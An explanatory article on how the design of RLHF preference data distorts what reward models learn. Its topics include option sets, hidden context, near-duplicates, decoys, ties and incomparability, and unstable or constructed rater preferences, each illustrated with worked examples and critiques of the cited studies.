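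The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quadrant, compared with only 41% of people's scores. Some of the spread among people is probably noise, since each person answered only about seven prompts per dimension and even random clicking would scatter their averages. Such noise doesn't explain the models' lean, because each model's score averages many more answers.

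Developers usually generate the options by sampling several responses from a model independently, with some randomness. On average, 15% of the sets of four that the models generated this way contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. More randomness didn't reliably help, because responses can differ in wording and still express the same values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, 60% of sets contained a traditional response and 53% contained a survival-oriented one, although the instruction mentioned neither kind of value.

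The researchers also tested what a model could learn from each kind of option set. GPT-4o acted as a rater with one fixed value, always picking the response closer to traditional values, for example, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With independently sampled responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original at promoting that value only about half the time, which is chance. That held even when the responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated responses, the fine-tuned models won around 70% to 90% of the time.

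The same judge labeled the data and graded the results, and it agreed with human labels in only 86% of cases on one dimension and 78% on the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much real raters would gain. It better supports the narrower point that a rater with a strong, steady preference can fail to convey it when the options hardly differ.

### Options the rater did not consider

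An option set can also be smaller than the developer believes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys peanuts while a robot watches. The shop stocks an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack that holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper considered both, and infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

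Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors. A simulated person picked the best available path across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot interpreted the pick as a choice from a different set of paths. The effect depended on how the two sets were related. When both contained the best path and one set contained the other, assuming too few options did slight harm and assuming too many helped by the same amount, so the errors canceled on average.

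The worst results came when the person couldn't choose the best path, and the person's actual options and the options the robot assumed each included paths the other lacked. The person's choice could then be the worst path in the set the robot assumed, and the robot inferred that the person wanted more lava and a longer walk. The average loss in these cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 in the next-worst group.

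Pairwise comparisons avoid the crudest version of this mistake because the database records both responses. But a rater who skims a long response and stops halfway has compared only its first half with the other response.

### An added option can reverse the learned ranking

Adding a response can change the learned order of two others even if every rater's opinion of those two stays the same. Suppose someone asks for a joke to open a wedding speech. Response A is a risqué story, B is a good pun, and C is a weaker pun. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40%, who dislike risqué jokes, rank them B, C, A.

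If the developer collects comparisons of A and B only, A wins 60% of them and gets the higher score. Now the developer adds C and samples all three pairs equally often:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B now ranks first. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices, with A set to zero. These scores imply that raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, but 60% actually prefer A. Training magnifies the error. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the penalty β is 0.1, training on the A–B comparisons alone would make A about 58 times as common as B, whereas training on all three pairs would make B about 21 times as common as A.

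The result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If the other two pairs are equally common, A scores higher when comparisons of A with B make up more than half of the data, and B scores higher when they make up less than half. A developer who samples responses from a model doesn't usually choose this proportion, since it depends on how often the model writes weak puns.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result behind the example. They define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion they are applying. In the wedding example, it is the rater's taste in jokes. With hidden context, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is each response's average chance of being preferred to another.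 The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score, and pairs sampled uniformly at random.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows why a response's score depends on its average win rate. Fitting the scores makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its observed one, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. A response with a higher average win rate than another therefore gets a higher score, even if it loses when the two are compared directly.

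It is debatable whether putting B first is a mistake. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, present a case with the same structure, in which three of five people put blue first but standard training favors red. They argue that the majority's favorite should win, and propose a rule that selects the option that beats every other head to head, if one exists, and otherwise may randomize among several. A defender of the Borda count could reply that nobody ranks B last, while 40% of raters rank A last, and that the comparisons with C reveal this. That defense is fair when someone has picked the options carefully, but much weaker when C is in the dataset only because a model happened to generate it.

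Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that hidden context does no damage if it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the learned order then matches the order of average benefit to raters. The two orders can differ when a minority has much more at stake. In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, but responses that include the information lose four comparisons out of five. No method can reliably recover the average from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater stands to gain.

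The effect also appears in real data. Anthropic collected one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harm, and a reward model fitted to both isn't told which question a rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model fitted to harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model fitted to both. They then had a reward model output a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range. This cut the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

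The theorem describes real training only approximately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, notes that voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an unlimited number of responses, and the model itself changes as the developer collects data.

### Near-duplicates

The natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model to choices among three or more responses assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this assumption fails for text. Suppose people guess a stranger's favorite pet, and "dog" and "cat" each get half of the picks. If "feline" is added with the same score, the model predicts a third for each. But "feline" means the same as "cat", so it should take its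 share from "cat" and leave "dog" at a half.

The mistake can make a popular kind of response look unpopular. Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" with short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. They had GPT-4 simulate raters, who picked a fuller answer about 70% of the time. The reward model learned to score fuller answers higher when each question offered one of each kind, but lower when each question offered one short answer and three fuller ones. In the second case, the three fuller answers split 70% of the picks, about 23% each, while the single short answer got 30%.

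Splitting such picks into pairs afterwards doesn't fix the problem. Suppose raters pick the short answer on 30 of 100 questions. Each of those picks counts as a win over all three fuller answers, which gives the short answer 90 wins. It gets only 70 losses from the other 70 questions, because each pick of a fuller answer counts as just one win over the short one. A complete ranking of all four answers avoids this because it also records that raters placed the other two fuller answers above the short one. This matters for Community Alignment, whose raters picked one favorite out of four.

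Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild when raters see only two responses at a time. Procaccia and colleagues proved that it persists, because near-copies still change the average win rates. In the wedding example, if three near-copies of the risqué story were added and all pairs were sampled equally, the story would rank first again, with an average win rate of 54% to the good pun's 52%. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each response less weight the more closely it resembles others. In a test with simulated raters and descriptions of Paris, near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under standard fitting but had little effect under their method. They leave open how common near-copies are in practice.

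Human votes depart modestly from the single-score rule. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes from Arena's site. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by both models' results against shared opponents. This is probably because voters have only a few differences to judge between two similar answers, so a small advantage counts for more. Correcting for this barely changed Arena's ranking. Arena scores whole models, and Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the same effect occurs in reward models, which score individual answers.

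### Decoys

Although a near-copy of equal quality takes votes from the original response, a clearly worse copy may win votes for it. Marketing researchers described this gain in 1982 as the attraction effect, or decoy effect. Suppose a rater is torn between a brief response and a thorough one. Adding a third response that is almost as thorough but badly organized makes the thorough one look good by comparison and could tip the choice toward it, even though nobody picks the third.

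No study appears to have shown a decoy effect in people rating AI text. The closest evidence comes from language models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports decoy effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates, and the strength of the effect depends on exactly how the decoy compares with the other candidates. The paper also notes that a badly placed decoy can have no effect on people, or the opposite effect. When Bakshi and colleagues offered AI judges three answers, two of them from closely related models, the added near-copy mostly took votes from the answer it resembled, as expected of a duplicate rather than a decoy.

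A decoy changes how people choose between two other options, so it needs at least three options to work. It can't affect raters who see only a pair of responses, but it could affect those who see four or more. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for AI judges that developers could also run on people. The test keeps two responses fixed, replaces the others, and checks whether the order of the first two reverses.

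### Whether fresh comparisons close the gap

A natural reply is that developers needn't rely on one fixed dataset. They can train a model, have raters compare its new responses, and train again. Any feature that training pushes too far will show up in those responses, and raters can vote against it.

This corrects the reversed ranking. After the first round, the model in the wedding example writes the good pun about 95% of the time and the risqué story about 5%, and almost never writes the weak pun. New comparisons between different jokes are therefore almost all between the risqué story and the good pun, and the risqué story wins 60% of them. If the second round adds as many of these comparisons as the first round had in total, the risqué story returns to first place even when the developer pools the two rounds. But only about one pair in twelve now contains two different jokes, so the developer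 has to sample roughly twelve times as many pairs to get them.

As training narrows what a model writes, raters see fewer pairs of answers that differ on a given feature. If a model uses numbered lists in 20% of its answers, 32% of pairs will differ on this feature. Once training has raised its use of lists to 93.5%, only 12% will. If the model never produces a feature, no pair will differ on it, and repeating the rating and training won't change that.

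One of the training methods that Zhang and colleagues tested resembles what the reply proposes. At each step, an AI judge compared the model's newest output with a stored response. When the stored responses came from independent sampling, this method, like the others, failed to shift the model's values. A longer process might do better if it used human raters and collected new comparisons over several rounds, which the team didn't do. It would still need a source of responses that the current model rarely writes.

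Negatively correlated sampling is one way to give raters more varied responses, but a person or a model still has to decide which differences to include. The Community Alignment dataset used this method, and its raters marked down responses that raised sustainability on prompts where it was irrelevant. Movva and colleagues suggest checking for such problems before paying for any labels. The first two steps of their method need only the responses, so a developer can list which preferences a set of responses can measure and change the responses if something important is missing.

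## Partial preferences: when neither response is better

A rater may prefer neither of two responses, even when they differ in ways the rater cares about. Suppose someone asks a model for a message to a friend whose dog has died. Response A fondly recalls the dog's habit of stealing socks, and response B is a quiet, formal condolence. The rater finds A warmer and B safer, and can't say that one is better. If the form only offers a choice between A and B, the rater picks one anyway.

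### Four ways to lack a preference

An indifferent rater judges the two messages equally good. An undecided rater hasn't reached a verdict but might with more time or information, for example about how the friend takes jokes. Two responses are incomparable if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and nothing else can be said about how they compare. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) adds that two things can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

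The small-improvement argument shows how indifference differs from incomparability and parity. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Joseph Raz used it in 1986. Let A+ be response A with one clumsy phrase removed, and suppose that:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If two options are equally good, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. Chang gives the example of choosing between careers in corporate law and philosophy when neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it needn't make that career better than the philosopher's. If it doesn't, the two original careers weren't equally good.

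### Is it only ignorance or vagueness?

The main objection is that people in such cases don't know how the options compare. Perhaps one career is better, but the difference is hard to see because the two are so unlike. Chang replies with a choice between coffee and jasmine tea. A drinker can find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. The question is only which one tastes better to the drinker, so it's hard to see what they could be ignorant of.

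Chang extends the reply to a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work in detail and concludes that neither is more talented. The committee has positive evidence for this, but unlike the coffee drinker, it could be wrong. A rater who judges the condolence messages by taste is like the drinker, while one who compares two medical answers may not know which is more accurate.

Another explanation, which the philosopher John Broome defends, is that "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. Chang replies that people can settle borderline cases arbitrarily. If someone has to sort a man with thinning hair into "bald" or "not bald", they can flip a coin, and they have no real disagreement with someone who sorts him the other way. But a coin flip wouldn't settle whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people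 happy, because people who answered differently would still have something to argue about. Chang allows that another kind of vagueness may leave room for argument, but thinks its defenders would have to explain it.

Chang imagines a line of sculptors to show that some of these pairs are still comparable. The line begins with Michelangelo, each sculptor is slightly worse than the last in one respect, and the line ends with the hopeless "Talentlessi". Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang argues that a tiny change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must be on a par.

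Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as the puzzle about removing grains from a heap does with "heap". *Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that the principle about tiny changes assumes what Chang wants to prove. Parity is therefore more contested than the claim that A and B aren't equally good, but a forced choice misrepresents the rater even if only that weaker claim is true.

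### What a forced choice records

Suppose raters compare the three condolence messages in pairs and must pick one from each pair. They choose A+ over A 95% of the time, because the clumsy phrase is easy to spot. They split evenly between B and either version of A. If the data contain equal numbers of all three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about +0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

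| Comparison | Raters' choices | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

A single scale of scores can't leave a response unranked, so the model scores B halfway between the two versions of A. It then wrongly predicts that raters prefer A+ to B and B to A, and it understates their preference for A+ over A. With β at 0.1, a language model that wrote A+ and B equally often before training would write A+ about 750 times as often as B afterward.

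If raters had been indifferent between A and B, they should have preferred A+ to B as well. A developer could therefore take a pair that split raters evenly, slightly improve one response and ask again. The same rater would have to answer each time, because a group can also split evenly if it contains two camps with firm, opposite tastes, which is a case of hidden context. Even then, raters may miss a small improvement between unlike messages that they would notice between near-identical ones. The unexpectedly lopsided votes between similar models on Arena's site fit that explanation.

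Forced choices can also make a fully rational rater look less than rational. Someone who always picks A+ over A but chooses at random when comparing either one with B will produce a loop a quarter of the time: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same general point about forced answers and calls the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". That is too sweeping, because several datasets let raters declare a tie. But a tie button alone doesn't show whether a rater finds two responses equally good or can't rank them.

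### Comparisons that hold everything else fixed

A preference can also be partial in the sense that a person compares options within a simplified mental picture, where one thing varies and everything else stays fixed. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to start from these comparisons and combine one person's many preferences into a single utility function. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives everyday examples of such comparisons, such as "this painting is better than that one".

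Suppose a parent asks a model how much ibuprofen a child can take. A rater prefers shorter answers when the content is the same, and answers that list warning signs when the length is the same. These preferences are consistent, but they favor different responses when one gives the dose in 40 words and the other takes 120 words to give the dose and the warning signs. Neither preference determines how much extra length the warning signs justify, because each was formed by holding the other consideration fixed. A developer who weights the two preferences equally may get a tie, but that tie comes from the developer's weights rather than the rater's judgment.

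Some questions involve several of these preferences at once. *Simple and composite partial preferences* describes a relic threatened by the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral. Ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10% chance that they all die. The expected number of deaths is one, but people may also have views about sacred objects and about the risks that firefighters accept as part of their job.

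Adding up simple comparisons can even contradict one of them. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives an example in which a person prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all equally strongly. Each win adds half a point and each loss subtracts half a point. A has two wins and B has three wins and a loss, so both score 1, although the person said that A was better. If the person also prefers B to a new option F, B moves ahead of A.

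Armstrong's repair chooses the scores whose gaps come closest to the stated strengths across all the comparisons. If each stated preference has a strength of 1, A scores two-thirds of a point above B. But if the person has compared only A with C and B with D, no comparison connects the two pairs. Armstrong then gives both pairs the same average score, which makes A and B equal by convention. The method always produces a complete ranking, even when the person didn't have one.

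### What other answer formats recover

A tie button spares raters from guessing. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proposed fitting such answers with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that dates from 1967:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ × exp(r(B)))

Swapping A and B gives the chance that the rater prefers B, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. θ is at least 1 and sets how readily raters declare ties. If θ is 2 and the scores are equal, a third of the answers are ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu proved that the ordinary model underestimates the gaps between scores when raters who would have declared a tie have to choose and do so at random. With θ at 2, that model would estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.90. They had to test their method on ties labeled by language models, because human datasets with ties were scarce.

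The formula treats a tie as a sign that two scores are close. That suits indifference, but if raters declared B tied with both A and A+, the fitted model would still put B midway between them. Ties can also reflect the question more than the responses. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% to 40% of the votes in three collections from Arena were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. Many draws may therefore mean only that both models got an easy question right. Rating systems usually move two models' ratings closer after a draw, but ignoring draws improved predictions of later votes by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random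 didn't help.

An "unsure" or "can't compare" button could distinguish incomparability from equality, but developers must then decide what to do with the answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that practical methods discard incomparable pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips. This removes cases in which a rater's values may conflict. Keeping them means giving each response several scores instead of one. Finding the smallest number of scores that fits the answers is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large dataset.

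Strength-of-preference scales show which answers are likely to last. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT questions on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, 148 were ties. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later. They favored the same response in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better", compared with 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". These figures come from only 75 comparisons, and a change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences, about a third of the judgments.

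A more faithful way to represent an incomplete ranking is to keep every utility function that fits the person's answers. *Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2017) studies such sets for preferences with the small-improvement pattern. One function might score A+, A and B at 3, 2 and 1, while another scores them at 2, 1 and 3. Both put A+ above A, so the person prefers A+ to A, but they disagree about B, so B stays unranked relative to the other two. Standard RLHF, however, needs a single reward. Averaging the two functions gives A+ 2.5, B 2 and A 1.5, the same order that the forced choices produced. A developer who wants to avoid imposing that order has to decide how the model should act when the functions disagree.

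A simpler option is to learn nothing from such pairs. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which tied or incomparable responses don't push the model toward either one. This avoids inventing a preference, but the model may still come to favor one of the responses because of what it learns from other pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead estimates how likely each label is to be correct, reversed or really a tie. Compared with models trained on the same data with direct preference optimization, its models scored 58.3 with no artificial ties added and 68.5 with 30% added, where 50 would be parity. The added ties were exact, so the test doesn't show how the method handles responses that people can't rank.

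### How datasets handle ties and disagreement

When several raters judge a pair, the developer also has to combine their answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a typical method. Each tie counts as half a vote for each response, "slightly better" counts as much as "clearly better", and the developer discards pairs whose votes split evenly. This removes both the pairs that every rater called a tie and the pairs on which half the raters firmly preferred one response and half the other.

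Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding cases where no rater had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

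The team read samples of these disagreements and sorted their causes into ten categories, several of which could apply to one pair. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, so some disagreements probably arose because only some raters noticed a mistake. Most, however, looked like differences of taste or interpretation. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the pairs with high disagreement.

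Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a leading standard reward model gave its favored response an average 84% chance of winning where raters agreed on a winner, and 76% where most raters had called a tie. The gap between the two responses' scores was slightly worse than chance at identifying strong disagreements among raters. Reward models that output a range of scores did better, at 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could flag some divisive pairs for a developer to review, but would miss many.

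In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), raters disagreed mainly about whether either answer was better. Six people judged 120 pairs, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the rest. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two people both picked a winner, they usually agreed. The group was small and judged answers to only 20 prompts, but the result shows that low agreement doesn't always mean opposite preferences.

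The rule for handling ties can therefore change what a dataset seems to show. In MultiPref, two of the four raters for each pair are crowdworkers and two are screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so about half of the experts' verdicts depend on the rule. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers favored opposite responses on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. Among the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally and no rule was needed, the figure was 9.2%.

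AI judges tend to pick a winner even when people call a tie or disagree. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-question comparisons ties, far fewer than people did. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, an AI judge named a winner about as often when MultiPref's raters disagreed (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). The team also looked at six ambiguous prompts where one model had asked the user what they meant, and the AI judge marked that model down on five of them.

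## Preferences formed while answering the question

Even a rater who firmly prefers one response may have had no view before being asked. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question draws attention to. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Both ideas are decades older than RLHF, the first from research on gambling and the second from research on political opinion.

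### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the average payoffs were almost the same:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

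About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Suppose a student who had chosen the safe bet now asks $3.90 for it and $6 for the long shot. The lowest selling price is the amount of cash the student finds as good as the bet, so by this measure the student prefers the long shot, despite having chosen the safe bet earlier.

Across six pairs of bets, students chose the safe bet 51% of the time, and in 83% of those cases they then priced the long shot higher. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. The students weren't choosing at random, although random choices could have produced this imbalance because the students nearly always priced the long shot higher. They rated the strength of their choices at about 3.1 out of 4, whether or not they later reversed them. In a second experiment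 with 49 pairs, choices depended on how much each bet could lose but not on how much it could win, and prices showed the opposite pattern.

The effect persisted in a third experiment, in which 14 students played the bets for cash. They saw every pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

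Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds and the possible loss. Slovic drew a general conclusion in a 1995 article on "the construction of preference". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Position* as the view that people build preferences on the spot from the considerations that seem relevant, rather than consulting complete rankings they already have. If raters do this too, the form of the task could change how they rank two AI responses, as it did for the bets.

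### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse studied surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions repeatedly over four years. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he reported that on some issues people's answers changed almost as if they were picking at random. If they had gradually been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart, but typically they didn't.

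Converse proposed that some people held a firm view that never changed and the rest guessed each time. Someone who guesses between two sides switches half the time, so if 20% of people switched sides between two interviews, about 40% must have been guessing, and half of those gave the same answer twice by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later survey research suggesting that people without opinions answer because they want to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant.

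### Slips and changes of mind

Answers can also change for more ordinary reasons. A rater with a clear preference might misclick or misread, or might think the matter over and reach a different view. In principle, asking again would separate the four cases:

| Why an answer changes | Asked again in the same way | Asked again with something else made salient |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually the same answer, with occasional slips | No difference beyond the usual slips |
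| Non-attitude | As likely to switch as not | As likely to switch as not |
| Constructed preference | Often the same answer, because the same things stand out | Shifts in a predictable direction |
| Change of mind | A new answer, which then lasts | The new answer lasts |

Distinguishing raters who are guessing from raters who have firm preferences but sometimes slip takes at least four showings of the same pair. Suppose 20% of raters reverse their choice when they see a pair again. It could be that 40% of raters are guessing and the rest always answer the same way, or that all raters have firm preferences and slip 11% of the time. A third showing doesn't help, since in either case 70% of raters give the same answer all three times. After a fourth, 15% of all raters will have split their answers evenly if 40% are guessing, compared with 6% if everyone occasionally slips. Raters in preference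 datasets rarely see the same pair even twice.

### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in two existing datasets. They sort answers into four categories. They recommend that developers discard or downweight non-attitudes, redesign questions that lead raters to construct preferences, and fix the task when a rating reflects confusion about it (a "measurement artifact"). Developers should train on the fourth category, genuine preferences, even when a rater hasn't fully settled them.

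The team searched PRISM, whose raters scored responses on a 100-point scale, for cases where a rater gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it once as balanced and once as evasive. Someone else gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

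The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistencies, not of all ratings. The team left out repeats that received similar scores, so the study doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. The 57% also depends partly on the researchers' assumption that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which led them to classify all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges as non-attitudes. Raters could also have given those scores carelessly or for a good reason, since PRISM's raters scored replies during a conversation and may have been annoyed with the model by the time it greeted them again.

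In a broader count, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs contained identical responses. In the rest, the rater may have liked one response better than the other. In an appendix, the rate is 55% across a wider pool of almost 44,000 pairs, so the figure depends heavily on which pairs count as similar.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the team used software to find prompts with similar meanings. With a looser similarity threshold than for PRISM, this produced seven pairs, and one researcher judged that three of them made the same request in different words:

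| Request | Average harm score, version A | Average harm score, version B | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Across all three pairs, 70.8% of raters' scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

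These figures depend on the claim that the versions are equivalent. Version A of the app prompt is about finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", a phrase that version B lacks. The researcher treated this difference as surface wording, but in a pair about self-injury counted the words "to avoid them" as a real difference that should lower the harm score. A rater who found version A of the app prompt less harmful could have been applying the same standard.

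To test the effect outside these datasets, the team surveyed 15 people with two pairs of reworded prompts. Two of them (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart. The sample is too small to show much about raters in general.

### The 18.6% of verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. They measured each rater's inconsistency as the variation in harm scores across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, divided by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will therefore look inconsistent.

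The team then drew five raters at a time and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips is about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the headline figure. Drawing from a random half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, but the team didn't make that comparison.

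The less consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable answers lean toward permissiveness rather than scatter evenly. The gap may partly reflect the scale, because someone who scores almost everything in a theme near 100 has little room to vary. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.5 points, since 13 points is the difference between the two halves.

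The PRISM repeats and the reactor prompts are better evidence than the flipped verdicts. Some raters give very different scores to the same or nearly the same thing, but it is still unclear how many do so or why.

### Choices that raters didn't notice had changed

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters with a trick that psychologists developed in 2005. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then handed them the other photograph without telling them and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect called choice blindness.

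Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After some of the choices, a new page showed a response labeled "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by discussing the planet Venus. When shown the other response, the participant praised it for saying that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

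Does failing to notice a swap mean that there was no preference? Not by itself. Participants made each choice with both responses in view, and the swap came afterward. To catch it, they had to remember an unfamiliar text and trust their memory over the screen. The reasons they wrote suggest that many did remember something:

| What the written reason matched | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Participant said the page showed the wrong response | 9.0% |
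| The response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21.0% |
| Neither (for example, "Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

In the second row, participants defended their original choice while looking at the other response. Only the 21% in the third row clearly made up reasons for the response they had rejected. Language models did most of this sorting, with some checking by hand. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swaps afterward, so some people may have noticed and kept quiet.

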